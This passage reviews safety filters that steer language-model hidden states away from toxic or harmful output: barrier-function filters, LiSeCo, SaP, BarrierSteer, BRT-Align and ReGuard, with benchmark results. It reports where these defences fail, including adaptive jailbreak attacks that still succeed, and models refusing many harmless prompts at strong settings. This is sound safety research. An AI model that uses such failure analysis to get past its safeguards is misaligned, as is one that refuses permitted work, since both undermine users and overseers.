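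The comparison favours the margin filter because the ordinary filter was not required to keep a margin. Lowering the ordinary filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would also have required a margin of 0.1 from the original threshold, but the simulation did not include this simpler solution.

The larger margin also required much larger control inputs, with a root-mean-square size of 24.2 compared with 0.43 for the ordinary filter. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021), in *High-order Barrier Functions*, describe a similar drawback of older barrier functions that become infinite at the boundary. These functions need large inputs near the boundary, which makes them sensitive to noise. Singh and colleagues expect most of the extra control to occur at low margins, but they report only the overall root-mean-square size, which a few very large corrections elsewhere could dominate.

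Singh and colleagues also added a disturbance to the input, chosen to do as much harm as possible, and ran 40 trials for each disturbance size. With disturbances of up to 0.1, 55% of trajectories crossed the threshold under the ordinary filter and 18% under the margin filter. The margin helped much less with disturbances of up to 0.2, where the figures were 78% and 65%. They derive a disturbance size that the filter should tolerate, but say the simulation does not yet confirm it.

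### Corrections without an upper limit

The size of the correction is (b − c) / ‖a‖. The vector a combines the gradient of the toxicity score with the first token's influence on the last, so if either is close to zero, even a small shortfall b − c can require a very large correction.

The gradient has to be zero at the points on the ellipsoid where the score is highest and lowest. The surface has no edge, so if the score had a slope at its highest point, a small step uphill would lead to a higher score.

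In the two-token simulation, the slope of the score is sin θ. Suppose that dh1/dt falls 0.2 short of the bound and that the first token's influence has strength 1:

| Angle from the safe direction | Slope of the score | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 5° | 0.087 | 2.3 |
| 1° | 0.017 | 11.5 |

The correction can be largest near the safest state, where it is least needed. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint may still require a correction there.

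A score on an ellipsoid of two or more dimensions can also have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the score is neither highest nor lowest. If a saddle point has a margin between ε and h_c, no correction can achieve the positive minimum rate there, because the zero gradient makes dh/dt zero however the last token moves. The guarantee of Singh and colleagues therefore excludes saddle points as well.

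Weak attention causes a similar problem. The first token's influence depends on how strongly the last token attends to it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with attention spread evenly, the first token receives a thousandth of the attention. The theorems put no limit on u, but a real system would need one. Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee when u is limited.

### Smooth substitutes for the classifier

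The function h1 contains the first derivative of the toxicity score, and dh1/dt contains the second. Both proofs therefore require a score with two continuous derivatives. If the classifier's score has corners, or if the classifier runs online and returns only a score, the filter has to use a smooth substitute, such as a network built from smooth functions and trained to imitate the original.

A substitute that errs by up to η can use up η of the margin. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an error of 0.03 keeps the original score at or below 0.43. An error of 0.1 uses up the whole margin, and an error of 0.15 allows scores of up to 0.55. The ordinary barrier filter has no margin for such errors, so it would need a lower threshold.

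The bound η has to hold at every point on the ellipsoid, including the many points that match no real text, so comparing the two classifiers on a collection of comments cannot establish it. A small η also does little to constrain the gradient. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100θ) to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 1. Such a term can create new points with zero gradient, including points on the boundary.

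### From continuous depth to separate layers

A real transformer takes a limited number of large steps. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that enough layers with small enough steps can follow the path of a given smooth differential equation as closely as required. With a trained model, however, the layers come first and somebody has to find an equation that fits them. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves that the layers approach a single continuous path as their number grows if their parameters also settle into a continuous pattern. Training a 32-layer model does not by itself ensure such a pattern.

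Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, treat each attention or feed-forward step of a trained model as an Euler step of size 1. They replaced these steps with a more accurate integration method in two Qwen3 models, then trained the converted models for another 100,000 training steps, starting from the original parameters. Their work shows that a trained transformer can be converted into a continuous model, but the result is a different model from the original.

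Large steps can break a barrier condition that works in continuous time. With α(h) = 2h, the condition allows a margin of 0.1 to shrink at a rate of 0.2. If that rate lasts for a step of length 1, the margin falls to −0.1. With a step of length 0.1, it falls only to 0.08, and the controller can then slow the decline. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, show how to tighten the condition so that the system stays safe when the controller acts only at fixed intervals. The extra margin grows with the length of the interval. Calculating it requires limits on how fast the system can change, which Singh and colleagues leave to future work. Breeden and colleagues' method also keeps the system safe between checks, which a robot needs. A transformer has no states between its layers, so a condition written for separate steps might be less restrictive.

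The theory also simplifies by assuming that the vectors stay on an ellipsoid. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT and Llama models normalise the input to each layer's computation but then add the result to the unnormalised vector. The vectors therefore change length and leave the ellipsoid. Their directions still move on a sphere, and the final prediction usually depends only on direction, so the theory might still apply to a score that ignores length. But a vector twice as long turns half as fast under the same push, which would weaken the controller in layers where the vectors are long.

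Even a filter that worked perfectly for one pass would control only one step of text generation, because the region changes with each new token. The conditions on h and h1 must hold again at the start of the next pass, and neither theorem shows that they will. Singh and colleagues also omit random sampling from their model, so a pass can end inside the safe set and still produce a token that makes the next pass start outside it.

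## Regions learned from labelled hidden states

A layer region stays the same for all prompts and tokens, unlike the last-token region, so its designers can define it in advance. They do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, on labelled examples. LiSeCo's region has a flat boundary, SaP's has several faces, and BarrierSteer's is curved. A more flexible boundary can fit the examples better, but the shortest path for moving a hidden state back across it is harder to calculate.

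### A flat boundary

For LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso trained one probe for each layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They started with 30,000 comments from Jigsaw's data, balanced between toxic and non-toxic, and used an existing RoBERTa classifier to give each a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The language models then read the comments, and the last token's state at each layer served as the probe's input. The probe takes the dot product of the state x with a learned vector w and converts it into a score:

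f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Training adjusts w until this score is as close as possible to RoBERTa's on 24,000 of the comments. On the other 6,000, probes in the middle layers were right about 90% of the time. Llama's probes did almost as well after training on only 250 comments.

If p is the highest score allowed, the safe set contains all states with w·x ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is a half-space. For a state outside it, LiSeCo makes the shortest shift θ that reaches the boundary. Any part of θ at right angles to w would lengthen the shift without changing w·x, so the shortest shift is a multiple of w. Setting θ = cw and solving w·(x + θ) = ln(p/(1 − p)) gives

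c = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·x) / ‖w‖²

Suppose w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and p = 0.2. Then w·x is 7, so the score is 0.999. The limit on w·x is ln 0.25, or −1.39, and ‖w‖² is 25, so c is −8.39/25, or about −0.335. The shift is about (−1.01, −1.34), which moves the state to (−0.01, −0.34), where w·x is −1.39 and the score is 0.2. A state that already scores below 0.2 stays where it is.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also derive, but do not test, a version that limits the length of the shift and lowers the score as far as that limit permits. With a maximum length of 1, the shift in the example would be (−0.6, −0.8). The score would fall only to 0.88, so the state would remain in the unsafe region.

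LiSeCo applies the correction separately at every layer from about the eighth onwards. Each shift is the smallest needed at its layer, but the shifts together may be larger than necessary, because a change at one layer alters the states at all later ones. Finding the best combination would require working backwards through the whole model for every token.

### From the probe's score to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tried target ranges from the bottom to the top of the scale, and the corrected states always scored within the chosen range. The formula predicts this, since the same probe defines the region and measures the result.

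The text was harder to control. Each model wrote new continuations of up to 100 tokens for roughly 160 to 180 non-toxic ten-word openings, half of which it had previously continued with toxic text. RoBERTa then scored the new continuations for toxicity. Lower limits steadily reduced the share of toxic continuations, but even the lowest did not eliminate them. LiSeCo reduced toxicity about as well as competing methods and kept perplexity close to that of uncorrected text. It also left harmless continuations almost unchanged, unlike methods that add a fixed vector.

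Control may be incomplete partly because the correction only changes the state along w. In the example, the shift leaves the state's dot product with (4, −3), a vector at right angles to w, unchanged at 1. If that direction also carries signs of toxicity, later layers can still use them. Cheng and Amo Alonso similarly suggest that a linear shift may not fully control a property that a linear probe can detect.

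If a layer's probe met the condition in the safety argument, by giving every possible state the score of the text that follows from it, correcting that layer alone would be enough. The researchers tested single-layer corrections when steering the models from English to Spanish, using the average probability that the output was Spanish:

| Layers corrected | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
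| Middle layer only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Last layer only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 |

The condition therefore fails at these single layers even for language, which the probes classify almost perfectly. It is less likely to hold for toxicity.

A probe may also fail on texts unlike those in its training data. The language probes learned from news, travel guides and books, and the researchers tested them on other kinds of English text:

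| Text to continue in Spanish | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral wrote Spanish comments in the code, while Gemma often used French or Portuguese, a problem that tests on only Llama and Mistral would have missed. The researchers did not run a comparable test for toxicity. They found that LiSeCo works less well when the prompt already has the unwanted property, and recommend using it to keep text acceptable rather than to repair it.

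### Several faces

A half-space cannot always separate toxic states from harmless ones. In the earlier example, open insults have states around (2, 0) and polite insults have states around (0, 2). Suppose that harmless texts have states around (1, 1). Any half-space that contains both groups of insults also contains (1, 1), the point halfway between them. With two flat boundaries, a filter can separate the insults from the harmless texts by treating a state as safe if neither coordinate exceeds 1.5.

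*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses up to 60 such boundaries. Its method, SaP (Safety Polytope), is named after the polytope, a shape with flat faces. SaP is meant to prevent harmful answers in general, such as instructions for a crime, and not only toxic language.

SaP first passes the hidden state h through a "concept encoder", which computes 16,384 features f = max(0, Ah + c), where A and c are learned. Each face k then sets a limit:

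φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k

The vector φ_k and the limit ξ_k that define each half-space are also learned. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) defines SaP's safe region as the intersection of these half-spaces, so a state is unsafe if it violates any limit.

The faces are flat in feature space, but the encoder can bend them in hidden-state space. Suppose h is a single number and the features are max(0, h) and max(0, −h), which add up to |h|. A face that limits this sum to at most 1 allows states from −1 to 1. A face that requires the sum to be at least 1 allows states at or below −1 and at or above 1, so the safe set has two separate pieces. The boundaries that Tran and colleagues criticise in SaP for being linear are therefore linear only in the features.

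For training, let v_k = φ_k · f − ξ_k be the amount by which a state exceeds face k's limit. Apart from terms that keep the features and weights small, the loss is

- Σ max(0, κ + v_k), summed over all faces, for a safe example
- max(0, κ − v_z), for one chosen face z, for an unsafe example

The setting κ is a margin. With κ = 1 and two faces, a safe state with v = (−2, −0.4) has a loss of 0.6 because it is too close to the second face. An unsafe state with v = (−3, 0.2) has a loss of 0.8 if z is the second face. This loss doesn't depend on how far the state is inside the first face's limit.

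The face z is normally the one the state violates most. Because a few faces could end up handling all the unsafe examples, training randomly reassigns some examples to other faces they also violate. Many faces were still inactive.

### What the faces represent

Chen and colleagues tested whether different faces respond to different kinds of harm. They trained 50 faces on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with 14 categories of harm, using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They then measured how much each face's violations revealed about each category. Without the encoder, one face was among the most informative for eight categories, whereas with the encoder, faces more often had a strong link to only one category. These values are relative to the best face for each category, so they do not show the absolute strength of the links.

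In another test, the researchers masked words in texts about child abuse and measured how each face's response changed. One face responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. In texts about terrorism, some faces responded to several subjects. The faces are therefore only partly specialised, and nobody could rely on a particular face to detect only insults.

For hate speech, the category closest to toxicity, separately trained polytopes classified 88.3% of examples correctly with Llama-2-7B and Ministral-8B and 85.0% with Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural network of similar size did equally well or slightly better, at 88.5%, 88.3% and 86.9% respectively.

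### Finding the way back into the polytope

When a state violates a limit, SaP looks for the nearest state inside the polytope, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. The encoder rules out a simple formula like LiSeCo's, so SaP takes 100 small steps to reduce a weighted sum of the distance and the violations. The final state may still be outside the polytope.

The sum also contains a term that can reward moving deeper into the safe region. Its weight was 5,000 for Qwen2, compared with 10 for the violations, so Qwen2's correction is not designed to be minimal. For Ministral, the weight was zero.

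The researchers tested SaP with nine attack methods designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. For each model, they trained the polytope on 80% of the attack prompts from the three most effective methods, leaving out one that adapts to the model under attack. They also trained an ordinary neural network classifier and used it to correct states in the same way.

| | Llama-2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
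|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of SaP as a classifier | 91.24% | 90.82% | 83.96% |
| Accuracy of the ordinary network | 97.28% | 92.90% | 87.56% |
| Successful attacks, no correction | 12.92% | 55.77% | 27.57% |
| Successful attacks, SaP | 0.26% | 3.25% | 11.81% |
| Successful attacks, ordinary network | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |

Qwen2's 11.81% is almost entirely due to the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time. The average for the other eight was 0.8%.

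The ordinary network classified states more accurately but was much worse at correcting them. Against one type of attack on Ministral, 74% of attempts succeeded with the network's corrections, compared with 48% without any. This can happen because labels only test which side of the boundary a state is on. A correction follows the slope of the score through unlabelled states, and nothing in the training ensures that this slope leads to safe text.

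Chen and colleagues report that SaP often made Ministral's answers to attacks incoherent. A meaningless answer counts as a failed attack, so the low attack success rate is partly due to this incoherence.

SaP hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Ministral scored 63.3% with it and 63.4% without. But when the researchers replaced the correction with a rule that outputs "Sorry" whenever the polytope flags a state, accuracy fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The polytope must have flagged many states in harmless questions, so the stable MMLU score shows that the corrections did little damage there, but not that the region was accurate.

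### Curved boundaries

In BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues replace the faces with neural networks. Each network b_k takes a hidden state and returns a number, which should be zero or positive for safe states. The standard version has four five-layer networks, with about as many parameters in total as SaP. They use smooth functions in place of max(0, ·), so the gradient exists everywhere.

The loss has two parts:

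L = Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h)) + λ Σ_unsafe max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε)

The first sum penalizes any b_k below zero on safe states. The second penalizes unsafe states whose smallest b_k is above −ε, so each unsafe state needs to violate only one barrier. The parameter λ sets the weight of missed unsafe states relative to false alarms. Training doesn't require assigning examples to faces, because the minimum selects the barrier closest to flagging each state.

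### One label for every token

Labels exist only for whole answers, so Tran and colleagues give each token the label of its answer, as Chen and colleagues did with their attack data. Tran and colleagues argue that this method suits language models because each state reflects the request and the answer so far. For example, "Sure, here is how" can have a different state depending on whether the user asked how to make a bomb or a cake. Copying the labels also produces about 2.75 million labelled states per model from 320 requests combined with various attacks.

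The drawback is that similar states can receive opposite labels. Suppose that 100 answers pass through almost the same state and 30 of them turn out unsafe. With a single barrier whose value there is b, these examples contribute

70 max(0, −b) + 30λ max(0, b + ε)

to the loss. If λ is 1, the sum is smallest at b = 0, so the state counts as safe. If λ is 3, it is smallest at b = −ε, so the same state counts as unsafe. In general, a state becomes unsafe when more than 1/(1 + λ) of the answers passing through it are unsafe.

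The learned region thus contains states that often occur in unsafe answers, including states where nothing harmful has yet appeared. This can help the filter intervene before the harmful part, but it also makes it correct harmless words. Conversely, a refusal that repeats an insult to reject it counts as safe throughout, including the insult.

Unsafe states made up 54% of the data for Ministral but 3.6% for Llama-2, which refused most of the requests.

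### Combining barriers and correcting the state

A state is safe only if the smallest b_k is at least zero, but a minimum has corners where the gradient jumps. Tran and colleagues use a smooth substitute called log-sum-exp:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h))

Here κ controls how closely B follows the minimum and is unrelated to SaP's margin. For barrier values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, B is 0.200 with κ = 100, 0.195 with κ = 10 and −0.61 with κ = 1. B never exceeds the smallest barrier value, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that all the barriers are satisfied. However, some safe states count as unsafe, as with κ = 1 here, where B is negative although all three barrier values are positive. The gap between B and the minimum is at most (ln K)/κ for K barriers.

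BarrierSteer works at layer 20. If h_t is the current token's state there and h_{t−1} the previous token's, the model's proposed step is h_t − h_{t−1}. When a barrier flags h_t, the filter replaces this step with the closest step u that satisfies the barrier condition

∇B(h_t) · u ≥ −α B(h_t)

and the new state becomes h_{t−1} + u. Outside the combined safe set, B is negative, so a larger α requires a larger step back. The simplest case has one barrier with B(h) = h, where h is a single number:

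| Previous state | Proposed state | Result for α = 0.01 | Result for α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.302 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.494 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the first row, the filter keeps the state in the safe set. In the second, the smaller α leaves the state almost where it was. In the third, the model's own step goes far enough toward the safe set that the filter accepts a state that is still unsafe, whereas LiSeCo would have moved it to the boundary.

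The theorem behind BarrierSteer guarantees that when a state is outside the safe set, the violation shrinks by a factor of e^(−α) per step, provided that a simple local model describes how the state moves. With α = 0.01, that is about 1% per token, so 37% of the violation could remain after 100 tokens. Tran and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only if the barriers have learned the intended safety property.

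### Results on four models

Tran and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests with standard attack methods. They trained the barriers on 320 requests and tested them on the other 80. The same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the final answers. They again did not train on the adaptive attack.

| Successful attacks | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
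|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine standard attacks, no filter | 19.50% | 51.19% | 6.06% | 23.89% |
| Nine standard attacks, SaP | 8.00% | 23.91% | 6.88% | 5.35% |
| Nine standard attacks, BarrierSteer | 0.00% | 0.83% | 1.28% | 0.66% |
| Adaptive attack, no filter | 70.00% | 74.00% | 72.00% | 62.00% |
| Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer | 53.00% | 19.60% | 1.60% | 24.80% |

SaP did much worse on Ministral here than in its original test, where it reduced successful attacks to 3.25%. Tran and colleagues note that some earlier tests included requests that also appeared in training. The two tests also used different attacks and training data, but the gap suggests that SaP's region fits requests seen in training better than new ones.

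BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs.

The correction strength behind these figures is unclear. The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for all four models, but the figures for every model except Qwen2 match the separate results for α = 0.1. The difference is large for Ministral, where 8.57% of standard attacks and 61.33% of adaptive attacks succeeded with α = 0.01.

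Another experiment tested whether BarrierSteer works mainly because it detects when to intervene. On Gemma, the researchers used the learned barriers only to flag states, then applied a fixed correction to each flagged state. Adding a fixed vector left 18.17% of standard attacks successful, and removing the state's component along a fixed direction left 12.50%. No standard attacks succeeded against the full BarrierSteer method, so it works mainly because it chooses a correction for each state.

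BarrierSteer is also much faster than SaP. On Qwen2, a correction took 2.40 milliseconds, compared with 190.67 for SaP with 100 steps and 139.97 with a single step. These times cover only tokens that needed a correction. Generating complete answers to a set of harmful requests took 35.27 seconds without a filter, 39.44 with BarrierSteer and 102.05 with SaP.

The log-sum-exp formula accounts for much of this speed. A version that enforces all four barriers separately took 33.77 milliseconds per correction. In a test with 60 smaller barriers, combining them instead of enforcing them separately cut the time from 274.77 milliseconds to 8.84.

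### The cost of stronger corrections

Tran and colleagues measured side effects with MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and XSTest, from which they took 250 harmless prompts that a model should not refuse. For Qwen2, the results were:

| α | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.89% | 62.00% | 27.60% | 55.69% | 24.94% |
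| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.80% | 28.00% | 55.72% | 13.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.80% | 29.44% | 55.65% | 12.95% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.67% | 60.13% | 50.24% | 12.36% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 2.67% | 76.93% | 37.80% | 7.25% |

The weakest correction is enough to defend against the standard attacks. It hardly moves unsafe states back towards the safe set, so it probably works by blocking steps that lead further away. A stronger correction is needed to resist the adaptive attack, but at α = 1 the model refuses three-quarters of the harmless prompts.

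A developer would have to tune the strength α separately for each model. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68% and reduced GSM8K accuracy from 62.55% to 10.29%. On Llama-2, even α = 1 raised refusals only from 42% to 49%.

Qwen2's GSM8K accuracy fell by almost half, from 24.94% to 12.95%, at the strength used in the main comparison. Tran and colleagues describe performance on MMLU and GSM8K as maintained and do not explain the fall. Accuracy fell just as much at α = 0.001, and three other methods that change hidden states produced similar scores, between 12.43% and 13.12%. The cause may therefore be something these runs had in common, such as the way the software modified the model, rather than the barriers.

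### Combining fourteen categories

Separate barriers could let a developer add protection against a new kind of harm without retraining the existing barriers. Tran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2 with prompts from WildGuardMix, which covers 14 categories, including toxic language, violence and copyright. They trained one barrier per category, then tested the barriers individually and together on 1,120 new prompts from all the categories.

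Without a filter, 22.77% of the answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and the log-sum-exp combination of all 14 reduced it to 0.86%, or about ten answers. The researchers then replaced the neural networks with linear probes:

| How the 14 barriers work together | Harmful answers, neural barriers | Harmful answers, linear barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp with κ = 0.01 | 0.86% | 2.89% |
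| Enforcing all barriers separately | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Enforcing only the two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% |

The neural barriers did better with every rule, which supports the case for curved boundaries.

The evidence that each barrier captures its own category is weaker. The barrier trained only on copyright reduced harmful answers across all categories to 5.71%, and the one trained on toxic language reduced them to 6.61%, the weakest result of the 14. The barriers may have learned to recognise harmful answers in general. The corrections may also have been strong enough to disrupt almost any answer, since this experiment used α = 1. On HarmBench, that strength made Qwen2 refuse most harmless prompts. The researchers did not report refusals or accuracy for the 14-category test.

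Setting κ = 0.01 makes the corrections even stronger. With 14 barriers, ln K / κ is 264, so B is roughly the average barrier value minus 264. Unless the barrier values reach the hundreds, B is far below zero even where every barrier is satisfied. The filter still acts only when a barrier flags a state, but its correction is then very large.

With κ = 50, where B is close to the true minimum, 7.59% of the answers were harmful, more than with a typical single barrier. The advantage of the combination may therefore come largely from the size of the corrections. Tran and colleagues instead attribute it to a small κ taking more of the categories into account. However, on Gemma, with four barriers and α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU accuracy from 71% to 44%.

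## States that lead to toxic text later

BarrierSteer's region includes both states where the text is already harmful and states that only tend to lead to harmful text. Control engineers define these two sets separately because it may be too late for a correction to work well before the first toxic word appears.

### The failure set and the value function

The failure set, or unsafe region, contains the states where the constraint function h is negative. The backward reachable set contains these states and every state from which the system will enter the failure set later.

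*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example from robotics in which a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm may push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. In one 28-step sequence, it hits them too hard halfway through. A classifier that recognises fallen blocks flags only step 28. The paper's filter flags step 14, when the blocks have started to tip and are bound to fall.

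The filter relies on a value function V, the worst value that h will take from now on. If the future is fixed, V is the lowest h along the path. If a controller can intervene, V assumes the best choice at every step:

V(x) = min{h(x), max V(x′)}

The maximum runs over the states x′ that the controller can bring about next. V equals h at the end of the sequence, and the formula computes earlier values from later ones. A negative V means the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts" (*When World Models Lie*, 2026).

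In 50 trials with the blocks, switching to the safest known action whenever V was low reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. The states that count as doomed depend on the actions in the filter's training data. In a driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter on data without right turns, and it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

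### A harmless text with no way out

Suppose that each word is one token, that the decoding rule keeps only two words at each step, and that h is 0.5 minus the toxicity score. An invented example has these texts:

| Text | Probability of the last word | h |
|---|---|---|
| People like you | – | 0.4 |
| People like you are | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| People like you are trash | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| People like you are vermin | 0.3 | −0.4 |
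| People like you deserve | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| People like you deserve respect | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| People like you deserve nothing | 0.1 | −0.3 |

A filter that checks only whether the next word makes the text toxic allows both "are" and "deserve". If the model picks "are", both possible words after it make the text toxic, so the filter blocks both. A stricter barrier condition can make this worse. With γ = 0.6, CBF-LLM's rule requires h to be at least 0.24 after the next word, which blocks "deserve" and leaves only "are".

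Applying the rule to V avoids the dead end. V is −0.2 after "are" and 0.2 after "deserve", so the filter blocks "are". By definition, V is never higher than the best V available at the next step, so a text with V of at least zero always has an allowed continuation. The function h generally lacks this property, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*.

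The size of the backward reachable set depends on which future choices V assumes. The set could contain the states from which some continuation is toxic, those from which the model's usual continuation is toxic, or those from which no correction can avoid toxicity. The table gives V for each definition, with greedy decoding as the usual continuation:

| Text so far | Worst continuation | Usual continuation | Best correction |
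|---|---|---|---|
| People like you | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| People like you are | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| People like you deserve | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three texts are unsafe if judged by their worst continuation, two if judged by their usual continuation, and one if judged by its best correction. A filter that used the worst continuation would reject the text before the model added a word.

For language models, the region where no correction helps also depends on what the filter is allowed to do. A filter that can end the answer at any word can always stop before a harmless text becomes toxic, so its region would contain only texts that are already toxic. The region is larger if the filter must choose among a few probable words or can make only small changes to the hidden state.

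### How BRT-Align learns to predict toxic text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this analysis to language models. Its method, BRT-Align, is named after the "backward reachable tube", the states from which failure occurs within a set time horizon.

A RoBERTa classifier for offensive language defines the failure set. It scores the text after each token, and h is 0.5 minus its estimated probability that the text is offensive. A separate network, trained on the language models' answers to BeaverTails prompts, predicts V from the last token's hidden state at layer 20.

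Karnik and Bansal formally define unsafe states as those from which no correction avoids failure. But they train V on uncorrected answers and assume greedy decoding, so the learned region contains the states from which the usual continuation is toxic. They call a harmful completion from these states "inevitable", which is true only if nobody intervenes. In the example, the region would include "People like you", even though a filter could still lead the model to "respect".

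They train V in two ways. RL-BRT-Align sets V equal to h at the last token and works backwards with

V(now) = (1 − d) h(now) + d · min{h(now), V(next)}

where d is 0.99. Setting d below 1 helps training converge, but it weakens distant warnings. Suppose that h is 0.4 until a final insult lowers it to −0.2. At k tokens before the insult, V is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.99ᵏ, which is negative only up to 40 tokens ahead.

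SAMPLE-BRT-Align is simpler and trains every state of an answer to predict the value of h for the finished text.

On Llama-2-7B, the RL version flagged 98.5% of unsafe answers and 25.0% of safe ones, and the SAMPLE version flagged 96.0% and 16.0%. SaP flagged almost every answer, while RE-Control, an earlier method that also learns a value function, flagged almost none. About 14% of Llama-2's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were unsafe. At that rate, around 60% of the answers the RL version flags would be safe.

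Karnik and Bansal report that the RL version flags harmful text an average of 7 to 10 tokens before it appears. Its first correct flag came at about token 7 to 12, depending on the model, compared with token 10 to 29 for the SAMPLE version. Early flags are easier to achieve with many false alarms, since a monitor could simply flag every answer at its first token.

### Steering with BRT-Align

When V falls to a set level, BRT-Align samples random shifts of the hidden state, up to a maximum length, and applies the one that gives the highest V. It therefore does not change states with a high V, but its corrections are not the smallest possible. For Qwen2-1.5B, the maximum shift length was 100, although the longest hidden state at that layer had a length of 80.

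The table shows results for the RL version. The first two columns cover all prompts, and the last two cover only prompts that led to an unsafe answer without steering.

| Model | Safe answers, no steering | Safe answers, BRT-Align | Unsafe answers made safe, SaP | Unsafe answers made safe, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 96.8% | 11.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.1% | 95.9% | 19.0% | 73.1% |
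| Ministral-8B | 92.5% | 96.6% | 21.6% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 29.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% | 98.3% | 40.3% | 67.4% |

BRT-Align corrected far more unsafe answers than SaP, but its overall gains are smaller than these corrections alone would produce. It made 67.4% of gpt-oss-20b's unsafe answers safe, which should have raised the model's overall rate of safe answers to about 99.4%. The actual rate was 98.3%, which suggests that steering also made some harmless answers offensive, although the overall results come from a single training run.

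As with SConE, the classifier used for steering also evaluated the results. Some steered answers were odd. Given the prompt "Regardless of your current feelings, how would", the steered model asked how you would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that coherence fell, especially for Ministral.

### Finding a safe alternative

BRT-Align searches for a better state only among random shifts of the current one. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead train a filter to choose a safe alternative action. They study language models that act as agents, for which refusing can be dangerous. For example, a car may crash if the model driving it refuses to steer when approaching an obstacle.

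The ReGuard filter is a small Llama model that estimates V for each possible action, assuming the best choices afterwards. If the proposed action has a negative value, ReGuard replaces it with the action it rates highest. Failure here means an outcome such as a collision, rather than something the agent writes.

In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 before checkout but could remove at most five items. Removing a cheap item lowers the total but can leave too few removals for the expensive ones, making failure certain several steps before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small Llama model that ReGuard is based on succeeded with five.

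In a simulated driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A version that received the car's exact position instead of a text description succeeded in 85.2%. But ReGuard often overestimated safety, and detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempts failed.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash. They combined it with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove by itself. The combination hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor often intervened when a crash was already unavoidable.

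In the test closest to ordinary text generation, ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated driver. The share of safe runs rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who listened only to urgent advice. ReGuard received the correct steering action, so it only had to express that action persuasively.

To generate text, ReGuard adds a multiple of each token's safety value to the token's z value, then samples as usual. This makes unsafe tokens less likely but does not rule them out. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that reliably shows whether an action caused harm. For toxicity, a language model can simulate the rest of an answer, but a classifier or a person would still have to decide whether the answer is toxic.

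### What "reachable" means under random sampling

Softmax gives every token some probability, so the region of states from which toxic text is possible covers the whole embedding space unless the decoding rule discards unlikely tokens. A more useful definition includes only states from which the probability of toxic text exceeds a set limit.

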